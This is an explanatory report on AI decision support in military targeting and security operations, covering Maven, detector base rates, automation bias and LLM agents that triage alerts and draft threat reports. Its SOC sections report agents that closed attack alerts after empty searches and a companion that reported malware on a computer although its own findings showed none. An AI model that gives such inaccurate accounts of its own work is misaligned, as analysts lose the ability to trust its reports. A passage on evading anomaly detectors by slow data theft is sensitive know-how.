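# How AI threat intelligence enters the decisions of military and security operators

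## The people, systems and terms involved

AI threat intelligence is information about possible attacks, attackers or military targets that machine-learning models (programs that learn patterns from examples) have helped detect, select or summarise. Companies use it to find intruders in their networks, intelligence agencies use it to follow foreign armies and governments, and armed forces use it to choose what to strike. In most of these uses, a person still makes the final decision, based on the information shown on screen.

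The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for managing targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes roughly the following sequence for an air strike. A drone films a road, and a computer-vision model, trained to recognise objects in images, draws a yellow box around a shape that resembles a military vehicle. Other software places that detection on a map, next to radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports about the same area. An analyst confirms or corrects the box's label. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A commander picks one, approves the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

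### Three kinds of operator

The operator is the person who acts on an AI output. Operators may be security analysts, intelligence analysts or military officers, whose jobs differ in pace and in the consequences of a mistake.

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's networks. Its analysts work through a queue of alerts, such as a login from an unusual country or a laptop sending files to an unknown server. They also read cyber threat intelligence, which is reports and data about attackers, their methods and their targets. For each alert, the analyst decides whether to close it, investigate further or act at once, for instance by cutting the laptop off from the network. The analyst may have only minutes to decide, because an intruder who has one machine will try to reach others. Closing a real alert leaves the intruder inside, but if the analyst acts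 on a false one, people may lose a service they need, though the team can usually restore it.

An all-source intelligence analyst combines satellite images, intercepted messages, reports from informants and public information into a written assessment. The analyst decides what to believe and how firmly to say it to a minister or a general. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, which the CIA published for intelligence analysts, Heuer (1999) observed that demand for interpretation peaks within two or three days of an event, usually before enough hard information has arrived. Errors in this work are slow to surface. Heuer quotes the US intelligence community's review of its work before the 1973 Arab-Israeli War. The review found that analysts had hastily compared each day's material with the previous day's and had not weighed the accumulated evidence.

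A targeting officer gathers evidence that a place or vehicle is a lawful military target, checks who else is nearby and proposes a weapon. A commander then approves or refuses the strike. This work can take days or weeks for a fixed site, but there may be only minutes for a vehicle on a road. A wrong decision can lead to deaths, either because the strike kills people who had no part in the fighting or because a missile launcher is left free to fire.

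### Decision support and autonomous weapons

All three operators use decision-support systems, which are software that gives a person information or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes what such software can do. It can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict what may happen next (such as where enemy troops will move), or recommend an action, such as attacking a particular target. A product may do some or all of these.

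The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons (DoD, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) points out that such a weapon need not contain any AI. A mine qualifies because it explodes when someone sets it off, without anyone choosing the victim at that moment. The same paper expressly excludes decision-support systems from its scope.

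The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters because their errors lead to harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier will fire on it unless something stops the weapon. If a decision-support system makes the same error, Blanchard and Bruun note, nobody is harmed until a person accepts the identification and acts on it. Safety then depends on whether the operator can challenge, correct or disregard the software's output.

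In practice the line can blur. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, a human operator decides whether to engage the target the system has detected and selected. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages it without waiting for that decision. The hardware is identical, and a setting moves it from one category to the other. DoD also defines a semi-autonomous weapon, which may find targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, provided that the operator decides which targets to engage. Much of that list also describes decision support. The wording is still in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap as the Pentagon brings AI into its arsenal. For any particular system, knowing who decides what in each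 mode is more useful than knowing its label.

### From raw data to the screen

Data goes through three steps between the sensor and the operator. In analytics, models turn raw data into detections, scores or alerts. In curation, software or people select, merge, rank and summarise those outputs together with other reports. Presentation is the display of the result, including its wording, colours, scores and explanations.

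Each step leaves the next person with less to look at. Suppose a drone films 400 vehicles in a day. The model flags 30 as possibly military. Ranking software merges duplicates, drops the weakest candidates and passes on five. The commander's map shows one of the five in red, at the top of a list with a score of 92%, and the other four in grey. The commander can question the red icon but can't see the other 395 vehicles. If the model missed a launcher among them, the later steps can't recover it unless someone returns to the video.

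Curation can also combine information that does not belong together. Software might attach an old report about a building to a new image of it, and the map would then show them as a single entry. The operator needs the entry's provenance to notice this. Provenance is the record of where each piece of information came from, how old it is and who has changed it. Presentation determines whether the operator sees that record immediately, has to click twice to reach it or cannot see it at all.

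Filtering is still justified, because without it most satellite imagery would reach nobody. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's satellites. With that much material, an operator can do little to check the filter by hand. Blanchard and Bruun make the related point that software that prioritises targets influences which possible targets the user sees and which of them get attention. A human analyst who confirms a label or cuts ten reports to a paragraph also narrows what the commander sees, so the information that reaches the commander depends on human choices as well as the model's output.

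### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. It produces errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the operator misses something because the system did not flag it. A SOC analyst makes an error of commission by disconnecting a server that the software flagged for data theft, although the log on the same screen shows an ordinary nightly backup. An imagery analyst makes an error of omission by checking every yellow box but overlooking a clearly visible launcher because it has no box.

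Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious mistakes. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports an experiment that compared people doing identical tasks with and without an automated aid. It attributes the omission errors to the presence of the aid rather than to a general tendency towards complacency. On the events where the aid did not fail, though, the people who had it did modestly better than those who worked without it.

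Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which a person rejects automated advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative. An analyst who has seen a detector mistake tractors for tanks twice in one morning may dismiss its next alert, even though this one shows a real tank. Appropriate reliance would mean rejecting the first two alerts and accepting the third, most likely after checking the image each time.

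A bad outcome does not by itself prove automation bias. If a detector's flags are right 95 times in 100 and the operator has no other evidence, following them is reasonable, even though five will be wrong. The operator needs to know how often a flag is right, which is easy to misjudge. Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* gives an example from the Vietnam War. A fighter plane attacks a US reconnaissance flight, and the American pilot identifies it as Cambodian. In tests, the pilot identifies such planes correctly 80% of the time. Of the fighters in the area, 85% are Vietnamese and 15% Cambodian. Most people wrongly put the probability that the attacker was Cambodian at 80%.

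In 100 such encounters, the pilot will correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes but will also call 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes Cambodian. Of the 29 reports of a Cambodian plane, 12 are therefore true, or 41%. The arithmetic is the same if a model replaces the pilot. The 15% is the base rate, which in threat detection means the share of all examined items that are threats. The 41% corresponds to precision, the share of flagged items that are threats. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement proves right, so a display that put "80%" beside each of those 29 reports would be poorly calibrated.

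### "Human in the loop"

Governments and companies often answer worries about military AI by saying that a human is "in the loop", meaning that the system does not act until a person approves. A person "on the loop" supervises and can stop a system that acts by itself. Both phrases describe the person's place in the sequence, but not what evidence the person has seen, how long they have to review it, or what happens to an officer who keeps refusing.

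One commander might watch live video of a launcher for twenty minutes, sitting next to the analyst who found it. Another might have an hour to clear forty recommendations, or ninety seconds each, and see a map icon, a score and a line of text for each one. Both are in the loop, but only the first could plausibly catch a mistake in the identification. The second is close to what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver" of system recommendations.

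Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, goes further and argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security, and that human control is sometimes the more dangerous option. Kahn's example is the catapult launch of a US Navy F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example is sound for catapult launches, which are a narrow task that the Navy has repeated and measured many times, and everyone knows at once whether a launch worked. Deciding who is inside a building has none of those features, so the argument for leaving control to the computer does not carry over to it.

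US policy avoids the phrase. DoD instead requires that the people who command or operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This standard leaves room for the carrier pilot but sets no minimum for time or evidence. The ICRC told the United Nations in 2025 that the humans who use a system must comply with the law of war and remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful. A commander is equally accountable with ninety seconds to decide or twenty minutes.

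### Errors older than AI

Operators made systematic mistakes long before they had models to advise them. For intelligence work, the main source on these mistakes is still Heuer's book, which grew out of articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) describes the book as an attempt to apply "heuristics and biases" research to analysts. This psychological research documents how people depart from logic and probability. One example is anchoring, the habit of starting from a given figure and adjusting too little. In an experiment that Heuer recounts, people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who started from an arbitrary 10% gave an average estimate of 25%, and those who started from 65% averaged 45%. Warning people about anchoring did not reliably prevent it. A predecessor's estimate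 becomes an anchor for the analyst who takes it over, and a risk score that appears before the analyst has opened the evidence may well have the same effect.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice and credit whatever fits an existing belief. Heuer cites an experiment in which people watched blurred pictures of everyday things, such as a fire hydrant, come slowly into focus. The worse the initial blur, and the longer they looked at it, the clearer the picture had to become before they recognised it, presumably because they had settled on a wrong guess and fitted the new detail to it. Heuer thought intelligence analysts were in the same position because they get their information early and in fragments, though he acknowledged he was assuming that the result would generalise from slides to foreign affairs. Groupthink occurs when members of a team suppress their doubts to preserve agreement.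 Heuer's book is about the individual mind and does not cover groupthink, but he described a similar pressure on analysts and their organisations to defend a judgement once the analyst has put it in writing.

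## How models turn sensor data and logs into detections

A detector takes in data, computes a score and compares it with a cut-off. In an image model that detects trucks, the score reflects how closely a patch of pixels resembles what people labelled "truck" in training, while in a network model that detects intruders, it reflects how far an event departs from normal traffic. Neither score measures hostile intent, so someone still has to judge whether the truck or the unusual event is a threat.

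### Finding a vehicle in a drone image

To train a detection model, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of pictures and give each box a category. The model predicts the boxes and categories, and a program adjusts the model's parameters (the millions of numbers that determine its output) until the predictions are close to the human labels. Many detectors are first trained on MS COCO, a public set of 328,000 images whose 91 categories include people, cars, apples and suitcases.

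Detection software first shrinks a video frame to a fixed size. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detector designs on military footage at 640 by 640 pixels. At that size, a truck 40 pixels long in a frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to about 13 pixels, which leaves little detail. The model then outputs boxes, each with a position and a score between 0 and 1 for every category. One box might score 0.81 for "truck" and 0.12 for "bus". Several boxes often cover the same truck, so many detectors keep the highest-scoring one and delete the rest.

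The last step is to apply a threshold to the scores. If the threshold is 0.5, the box with a score of 0.81 appears on the screen and a box with 0.46 does not. Operators can read 0.81 as an 81% chance that the object is a truck only after someone has checked the model's calibration on similar images.

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and later produced the Maven Smart System, at first ran this procedure on each video frame separately. If the threshold is 0.5 and a pickup scores 0.52, 0.47 and 0.55 in three successive frames, its box appears, vanishes and comes back. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 history of the programme, describes the effect in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). She says the flickering distracted the analysts in Somalia, the models were "picking up everything", and the analysts soon stopped using them.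 They started using the models again after a Maven specialist joined them and helped tune the display. In one live operation after that, an algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted.

### Scoring an event on a network

An anomaly detector starts from logs, which record the time of each event, the account, the machine, the country of the connection and the amount of data sent. It calculates what is normal for each account over a past period, say 90 days, then scores new events by how rare they are.

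Suppose an employee's account logs in at 3 a.m. from abroad and uploads a large file. In the past 90 days, 2% of the account's logins came at that hour, one in 500 came from that country, and one session in 1,000 involved an upload that large. A simple detector turns each probability *p* into a surprise score, −log₂(*p*), and adds the three:

5.6 + 9.0 + 10.0 = 24.6

With a threshold of 20, the detector flags the session. A 3 a.m. login from the employee's home country with an ordinary upload would score about 6, too low to be flagged.

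Adding the scores assumes that the three features are independent. But an employee who travels to a distant time zone logs in from a new country and at an odd hour because of the same trip, so this detector counts the trip twice. More elaborate models learn which features go together, but they still measure rarity. Detectors that measure rarity need no examples of past attacks, so they can flag new methods. However, many rare events are harmless, such as an administrator restoring a backup in the middle of the night.

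Imagery analysts use the same idea and call it change detection. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) describes it as finding deviations from a known baseline across wide areas. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that studies satellite and aerial imagery. The method flags harmless changes, such as a new barn, as well as significant ones, such as a new building at a missile base.

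### Thresholds and base rates

How far an operator should believe a flag depends on three quantities. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the true-positive rate (the share of threats that the detector flags) and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that it flags). Then

precision = (*b* × *t*) ÷ (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A detector's precision is the number of real threats it flags divided by the total number of objects it flags. If 100 of 100,000 objects are real threats, a detector that catches 95% of the threats and flags 1% of the harmless objects produces 95 true flags and 999 false ones. Its precision is 95 ÷ 1,094, or about 9%.

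This detector classifies 98,996 of the 100,000 objects correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. A detector that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99.9%.

Moving the threshold trades missed threats against false flags. The figures below are invented, but real detectors follow the same pattern.

| Threshold | Threats caught | Threats missed | False flags | Precision |
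|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |

The best row depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which a person has to judge because the model can't calculate it. If missing a threat does harm *M* and a false flag does harm *F*, flagging an item makes sense when its probability of being a threat is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). Someone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false flag should therefore flag anything above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The rule requires calibrated scores and assumes that every false flag is equally harmful, which stops being true once analysts have more alerts than they can read.

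In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson reports that US officials expect to accept more error at sea than on land, reasoning that a wrong shot at sea hits water instead of the civilians it would hit in a city. In the case they have in mind, commercial ships have had time to leave a section of sea, and the military treats everything still there as hostile. The argument is partly about base rates. If half the objects in that area are enemy vessels, the detector from the example above reaches 99% precision without any improvement to the model. If fishing boats have stayed behind, precision falls again, and a commander who has assumed that all civilian vessels left may not notice.

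Licence-plate cameras can have low precision in everyday use. Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 cases in which the town's cameras had flagged a vehicle as stolen or linked to a felony. According to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026), 71% of the flags were wrong, leaving about 414 correct. The figure doesn't measure how many stolen cars the cameras failed to flag.

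Bredenkamp (2026) told Congress in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* that the data reaching NGA will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. If the mix of objects and the false-positive rate stay the same, the number of false positives will also more than triple.

Because precision changes with the threshold, researchers often report average precision (AP), which covers all thresholds at once. They lower the threshold step by step and record the precision at each level of recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate. AP is the area under the resulting curve. *MKSNet* (2025), a paper on finding small objects in aerial images, gives it as

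AP = ∫₀¹ *P*(*r*) d*r*

where *P*(*r*) is the precision at recall *r*. An AP of 30% does not mean that the model finds 30% of the vehicles. It means that precision, averaged over every level of recall, is 30%.

### The people behind the labels

A model reproduces the decisions of the people who labelled its training data. Project Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the US armed services. Manson told The Wire China, a news magazine, that the volunteers' labels were inconsistent and that some volunteers, fed up with the work, scrawled expletives on the imagery. Maven then tried a series of companies, with varying success. NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

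Labelling conventions affect a model's score even when the labellers are careful. Liezenga and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the model's box overlapped the human's box by a set amount. Their labellers had included a tank's gun barrel in the box, but models trained on civilian vehicles drew the box around the hull, so some scored lower even though they had found the tank. The researchers point out that a soldier would mostly care that the model had found the vehicle at all.

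Developers also choose which categories a detector can report. The detector in *Aircraft Detection in Satellite Imagery using Deep Learning Object Detectors* (2026) has categories for civilian aircraft, military aircraft, private aircraft and background, but none specifically for a chartered airliner carrying soldiers. Liezenga and colleagues merged battle tanks, vans and family cars into a single "vehicle" class because the civilian training data had no tanks, and they acknowledge that a human would have to judge the threat. Pierson notes that "tank or truck" is often enough for analysis, while targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90. Pierson adds that labels for harmless things often matter as much as labels for targets. A model trained on many tanks and few excavators may not learn to tell them apart.

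A correct detection can still contribute to a disastrous decision. During the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, a Maven algorithm detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on Manson's book, recounts what the survivor told reporters, which was that three farm labourers were driving home from work at an olive press, and that two of them died and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the algorithm correctly detected a vehicle, and the people on the operation judged it dangerous, presumably because of where and when it appeared.

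Anomaly detectors depend on similar choices, even though nobody labels their data event by event. Engineers decide which logs to collect, how long the baseline period lasts and which alerts to suppress. If an intruder was already active during the baseline period, the detector learns to treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

### New terrain, new equipment and deception

A model can learn to identify an object partly by its background. If every truck in the training set stands on sand, the model learns to rely partly on the contrast between dark metal and pale ground, which is missing in a forest. Maven's models had this problem. Manson told The Wire China that they had become good enough in the desert, but that their accuracy dropped to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was largely green.

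In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise tanks or find objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had blown off, so they were useless for assessing damage after a strike. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The US team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain the models. The scores began to recover, but this took time, and Manson points out that an army may want its detectors most in the opening days of a war. Even a drop of spray on the lens has interrupted tracking on a drone boat with a single camera.

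More training data helps where it matches the new conditions, but it can hurt elsewhere. Liezenga and colleagues trained their models further on VisDrone, a set of drone footage from Chinese cities. For one mid-sized model, average precision rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial military footage but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground footage. All the military aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, some of it in snow, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location.

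Military images for training models are scarce. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) uses a dataset of 1,700 images, about half a percent of the number in MS COCO. Pierson adds that government secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model after an adversary changes its equipment or camouflage.

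Camouflage lowers a real target's score below the threshold, whereas a decoy is a worthless object made to score high. An inflatable tank with the right outline can look real to a camera, and if it scores as high as real tanks, raising the threshold will not remove it. Suppose an army parks 10 real tanks among 40 good decoys and the detector flags 90% of both. The operator sees 45 flags, of which only 9 are real, a precision of 20%. Another kind of sensor, such as one that detects engine heat, might distinguish the tanks from the decoys, unless the enemy puts heaters in the decoys.

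Armed forces have little reason to publish how well their detectors cope with decoys, since an enemy would use the figures. Liezenga and colleagues included vehicles obscured by trees and rain in their published test, but they mention no decoys.

Intruders on a network can avoid detection by acting like ordinary users. An attacker with a stolen password can log in during office hours from the employee's own country and copy 10 megabytes a day for 40 days, instead of 400 megabytes in one night, so that no single day looks unusual. A detector that adds up uploads over weeks could catch this, but it would also flag employees who have started a data-heavy project.

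### Published accuracy of military detectors

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Press reports in 2024 put Maven at about 60% correct identification, against 84% for human analysts. These figures describe older models, as do the low scores from the Philippines and Ukraine, which Manson made widely known only in 2026. It is also unclear what "accuracy" means in most of these reports. A figure of 30% could be the share of vehicles that the model found or the share of its detections that were correct, and a targeting officer would treat the two very differently.

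Little has been published since about how well detectors perform in service. The CSIS explainer on the Maven Smart System gives no accuracy figure, although it draws on unpublished Palantir documents. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says Maven distinguishes objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". Testing may be becoming more systematic. In 2025 NGA's director, quoted by the government-technology news site MeriTalk, said the agency had drawn up formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card (a summary sheet for each model), and had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge whether its algorithms were better or worse than humans because it had no baseline for human performance.

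The most detailed open figures come from Liezenga and colleagues, who work at eight European defence companies and research institutes. They tested the detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage that could not have been in any public model's training data. The best model reached an AP of 29.3% when a box counted as correct if it shared with the human-drawn box at least half of the area the two covered together. On a stricter measure, which averages results at this and higher overlap thresholds, every model stayed below 10% for small objects seen from the air. For large objects, every model without the extra drone training scored at least 41% on the same strict measure.

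These numbers are not estimates for Maven or any other fielded system. The models had learned from civilian pictures, several of the designs were years old, and the largest versions of one promising design were too expensive to train. The test does show that an armed force cannot download a good civilian detector and expect it to work, and the researchers conclude that training on military data is still crucial. At the other extreme, *Aircraft Detection in Satellite Imagery using Deep Learning Object Detectors* reports 97% precision in a civilian-style test, but that figure holds for one dataset and would change with the threshold and the share of aircraft in the pictures.

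Accurate predictions can still be too broad to use. *To Know What You Do Not Know* (van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) describes models that predicted crime in Washington, D.C., with high accuracy, but the predicted hot spots covered the entire pedestrian area downtown, so the police could not act on them.

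## How security analysts triage AI-ranked alerts and threat reports

Network detectors produce far more alerts than a security team can investigate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) puts the volume at tens of thousands a day, of which only a negligible share are confirmed as intrusions. Many of the others are "benign triggers", in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. Analysts triage alerts to separate these from real intrusions.

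### A shift in the SOC

Suppose 10,000 alerts reach a SOC during an eight-hour shift. Software groups alerts that share a machine, an account or a time window into perhaps 2,000 cases. It then adds facts the alerts lack to each case, such as who owns the machine, how important it is and whether any threat report mentions the address it contacted. A model uses those facts to rank the cases.

A first-tier analyst opens the case at the top of the queue, looks up the reputation of the addresses and files involved, searches the logs for related activity, and closes or escalates it. Senior analysts investigate the escalated cases, work out how the intruder got in and what they did, and organise the response. They also hunt for intrusions that no rule flagged and adjust rules that fire too often.

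If six first-tier analysts spend five minutes on each case, they can open about 580 of the 2,000. AI can now do part of nearly every triage step, though few security operations centers use it for all of them.

| Step | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Merge related alerts into one case | Separate cases that do not belong together |
| Enrichment | Add machine details, past cases and threat reports | Supply local knowledge that no database holds |
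| Ranking | Order the queue by estimated urgency | Decide how far down the queue to work |
| Verdict | Draft "malicious" or "benign", with reasons | Accept, change or reject the draft |
| Closure | Close cases with a benign verdict | Review some of the closed cases, if the SOC requires it |
| Response | Lock an account or isolate a machine | Approve actions that could interrupt business |

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security operations centre (SOC) practitioners from 17 organisations about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Practitioners valued LLMs most for summarising threat reports and drafting incident reports, and a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection. But the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already deployed one to triage "impossible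 traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

The practitioners disagreed about letting software respond to an attack by itself. One analyst argued that delay is the greater risk, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated actions were too risky. The argument for speed works for a single account but is much weaker for a critical server, where a wrong decision could stop the business.

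### Draft verdicts from AI agents

An AI agent for triage is an LLM that can run its own searches before it gives a verdict. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a simple one that receives an enriched alert, decides whether to escalate or close it, and records its reasons. The agent judged all six test alerts correctly, but the researchers had invented the alerts, and six is too few to estimate an error rate.

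In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly. Half of those alerts were real attacks, a far higher share than any security operations center sees. In a second set of 35 alerts, which included five attacks, GPT-5 missed one attack and still reached 97% accuracy, compared with the 86% it would have scored by closing every alert as harmless.

Tsegai and colleagues built a harder test, in which the agent starts with a single alert and must decide for itself what to look for. They replayed four days of recorded network activity through a working monitoring system and sampled 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. Five common agent designs, all running on the same model, missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

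The agents' search records help explain why they missed attacks. When an agent's searches for surrounding activity returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Asking the agents to check their own work made the results worse. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it, although nobody may look at a closed alert again.

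Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. One agent plans the searches and reaches a verdict, a second runs the searches, a third challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth decides. The fourth agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and can order another round of searches. AIDA missed 3% of the attack alerts. It sent 18% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 9% to 14% for the other designs.

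These results may not carry over to a quieter attack. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, which fired because the attacker was noisily scanning a website. Neither rule fired on harmless activity in the sample, so escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Only two alerts came from the intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine. AIDA also had an advantage because its designers had already studied how other agents failed on the same alerts.

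*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafts verdicts for analysts in a working SOC. The companion's verdict matched the analyst's on 72 tickets and conflicted on seven. In all seven, the companion had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign, and six of these were judgement calls.

The seventh was a clear error by the companion. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. The rule fired because some password-stealing malware uses such sites, and the alert linked to a page about one such program as background. The companion reported that program as though it were on the computer, even though its own draft stated that no matching activity had turned up there. The analyst caught the mistake, which the researchers take as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. That inference is fair for false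 alarms, but comparing verdicts cannot reveal an attack that both the companion and the analyst called benign, and missing an attack lets the intruder stay.

### How language models help write threat reports

The background link that misled the companion was cyber threat intelligence. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft's threat-intelligence team produces this kind of intelligence from public sources. Analysts say it typically takes several hours to work through the incident in one article.

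A crawler first collects articles. In triage, the team rejects those without usable information and scores the rest by priority, with 1 the most urgent. An attack that exploits a previously unknown flaw at a single company scores 1, while defacement of that company's website scores 3. In the next stage, deep search, analysts follow links and run searches for more about the same incident. They then draft a report covering the suspected attacker, how the attack worked and recommended defences. They also list indicators of compromise, which are traces such as malicious addresses and file fingerprints, and match the attacker's behaviour to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. The team keeps searching and revising until it finds nothing substantial to add.

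Chen and colleagues tested LLMs on each stage against the work of Microsoft's experts. The models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, are several generations old, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o accepted 99% of the articles that the experts had accepted, but the experts had rejected 64% of the articles it accepted. Analysts using such a filter would miss few relevant articles but would have to read many irrelevant ones. The priority scores are more worrying. The models matched the expert's score only 55% to 60% of the time, and they tended to understate urgency, with scores averaging about half a point too high on a scale where lower numbers are more urgent.

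About 82% of the indicators that GPT-4o extracted during drafting were correct. It did much worse with attack techniques. It found 23% of those the experts had listed, and 28% of the techniques it named were correct. An indicator usually appears word for word in the article, whereas a technique has to be inferred from a description of what the attacker did.

The team's production system, the Threat Research Agent, adds searches, source links and a check against VirusTotal, a database of known malicious files and addresses. Experts review each draft, and their corrections go into later instructions to the model. The paper's text says the system raised the precision of indicators by 26 percentage points, but its results table shows gains of only two to five. The descriptions of attackers improved more. For GPT-4o, their average accuracy score rose from 1.5 to 2.7 out of 5.

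The experts mostly correct passages that need context or exact technical knowledge. They called one draft accurate but "sparse" because it named a hacking group without its history or usual victims. One model mistook the identifier of a software revision for the fingerprint of a malicious file. A SOC that loaded that identifier into its detectors would be searching for something that was never a threat. Checking fingerprints against the VirusTotal database catches some of these errors, but new malware may not be in it yet. In a draft about an attack on Ivanti's remote-access products, three of the four fingerprints were missing from the database.

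During review, the experts also found details they had missed. In a report on hijacked MikroTik routers, the system flagged that many of the devices had shipped with an administrator account and a blank password. The expert had read several articles on the case without noticing this.

### What threat-report vendors leave out

Even a perfect summary of threat reports can contain only what somebody has reported. For *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) collected 13,308 public threat reports from two decades and used OpenAI's o3 model to extract who had attacked whom, where and why. After they removed duplicates and other unusable files, 12,723 records from 1,626 vendors remained. "Vendor" here means anyone who publishes reports, including government agencies and news sites, though most are security companies.

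About 88% of the vendors covered fewer than ten each of attackers, countries and business sectors. Larger vendors also specialised. One published heavily on the hacking groups Lazarus and Kimsuky, and another on the group TA505.

Suarez-Roman and colleagues measured the overlap between two vendors by dividing the number of facts both had reported about an attacker by the number either had reported. The average overlap was 23% among the 30 largest vendors and 1.3% across all vendors. For the 100 most-reported attackers, the best single vendor typically supplied less than 30% of the known facts, and it took more than 14 vendors to approach full coverage. Buying more sources fills gaps in country and sector coverage sooner than gaps in attacker coverage. The ten largest vendors together covered 75% of the country-sector combinations in the data, but only 31% of the attackers.

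Some of this apparent disagreement may come from names, because vendors invent their own labels for hacking groups. Suarez-Roman and colleagues merged two names only when at least three of five reference lists agreed, so any alias they missed counts as a separate attacker and makes coverage look more fragmented than it is. Their collection is also mainly Western and 96% English, and it leaves out private reports. They found that it held 58% of the 2021 output of seven large vendors.

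A SOC's ranking model can inherit these gaps through enrichment. Suppose a bank in Central Asia buys two threat feeds whose publishers mostly watch North America. An attacker who is active only in the bank's region breaks in from an address that neither feed lists, because neither publisher was watching there. The lookup returns nothing, so the case gets no extra points and ranks lower in the queue. If an agent then treats the empty lookup as evidence that the activity is harmless, as the agents in Tsegai and colleagues' test treated empty log searches, it closes the case.

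Gaps can also bias how a model classifies the motive for an attack. In the reports with a known target, espionage was the motive in every case from Laos and Uzbekistan and in 98% of those from Cambodia. Suarez-Roman and colleagues conclude that espionage is often the main threat to smaller countries. The pattern may also arise because international vendors notice spies in a foreign ministry but not thieves in a local shop. A model trained on these reports would be more likely to classify an ordinary theft in Laos as espionage.

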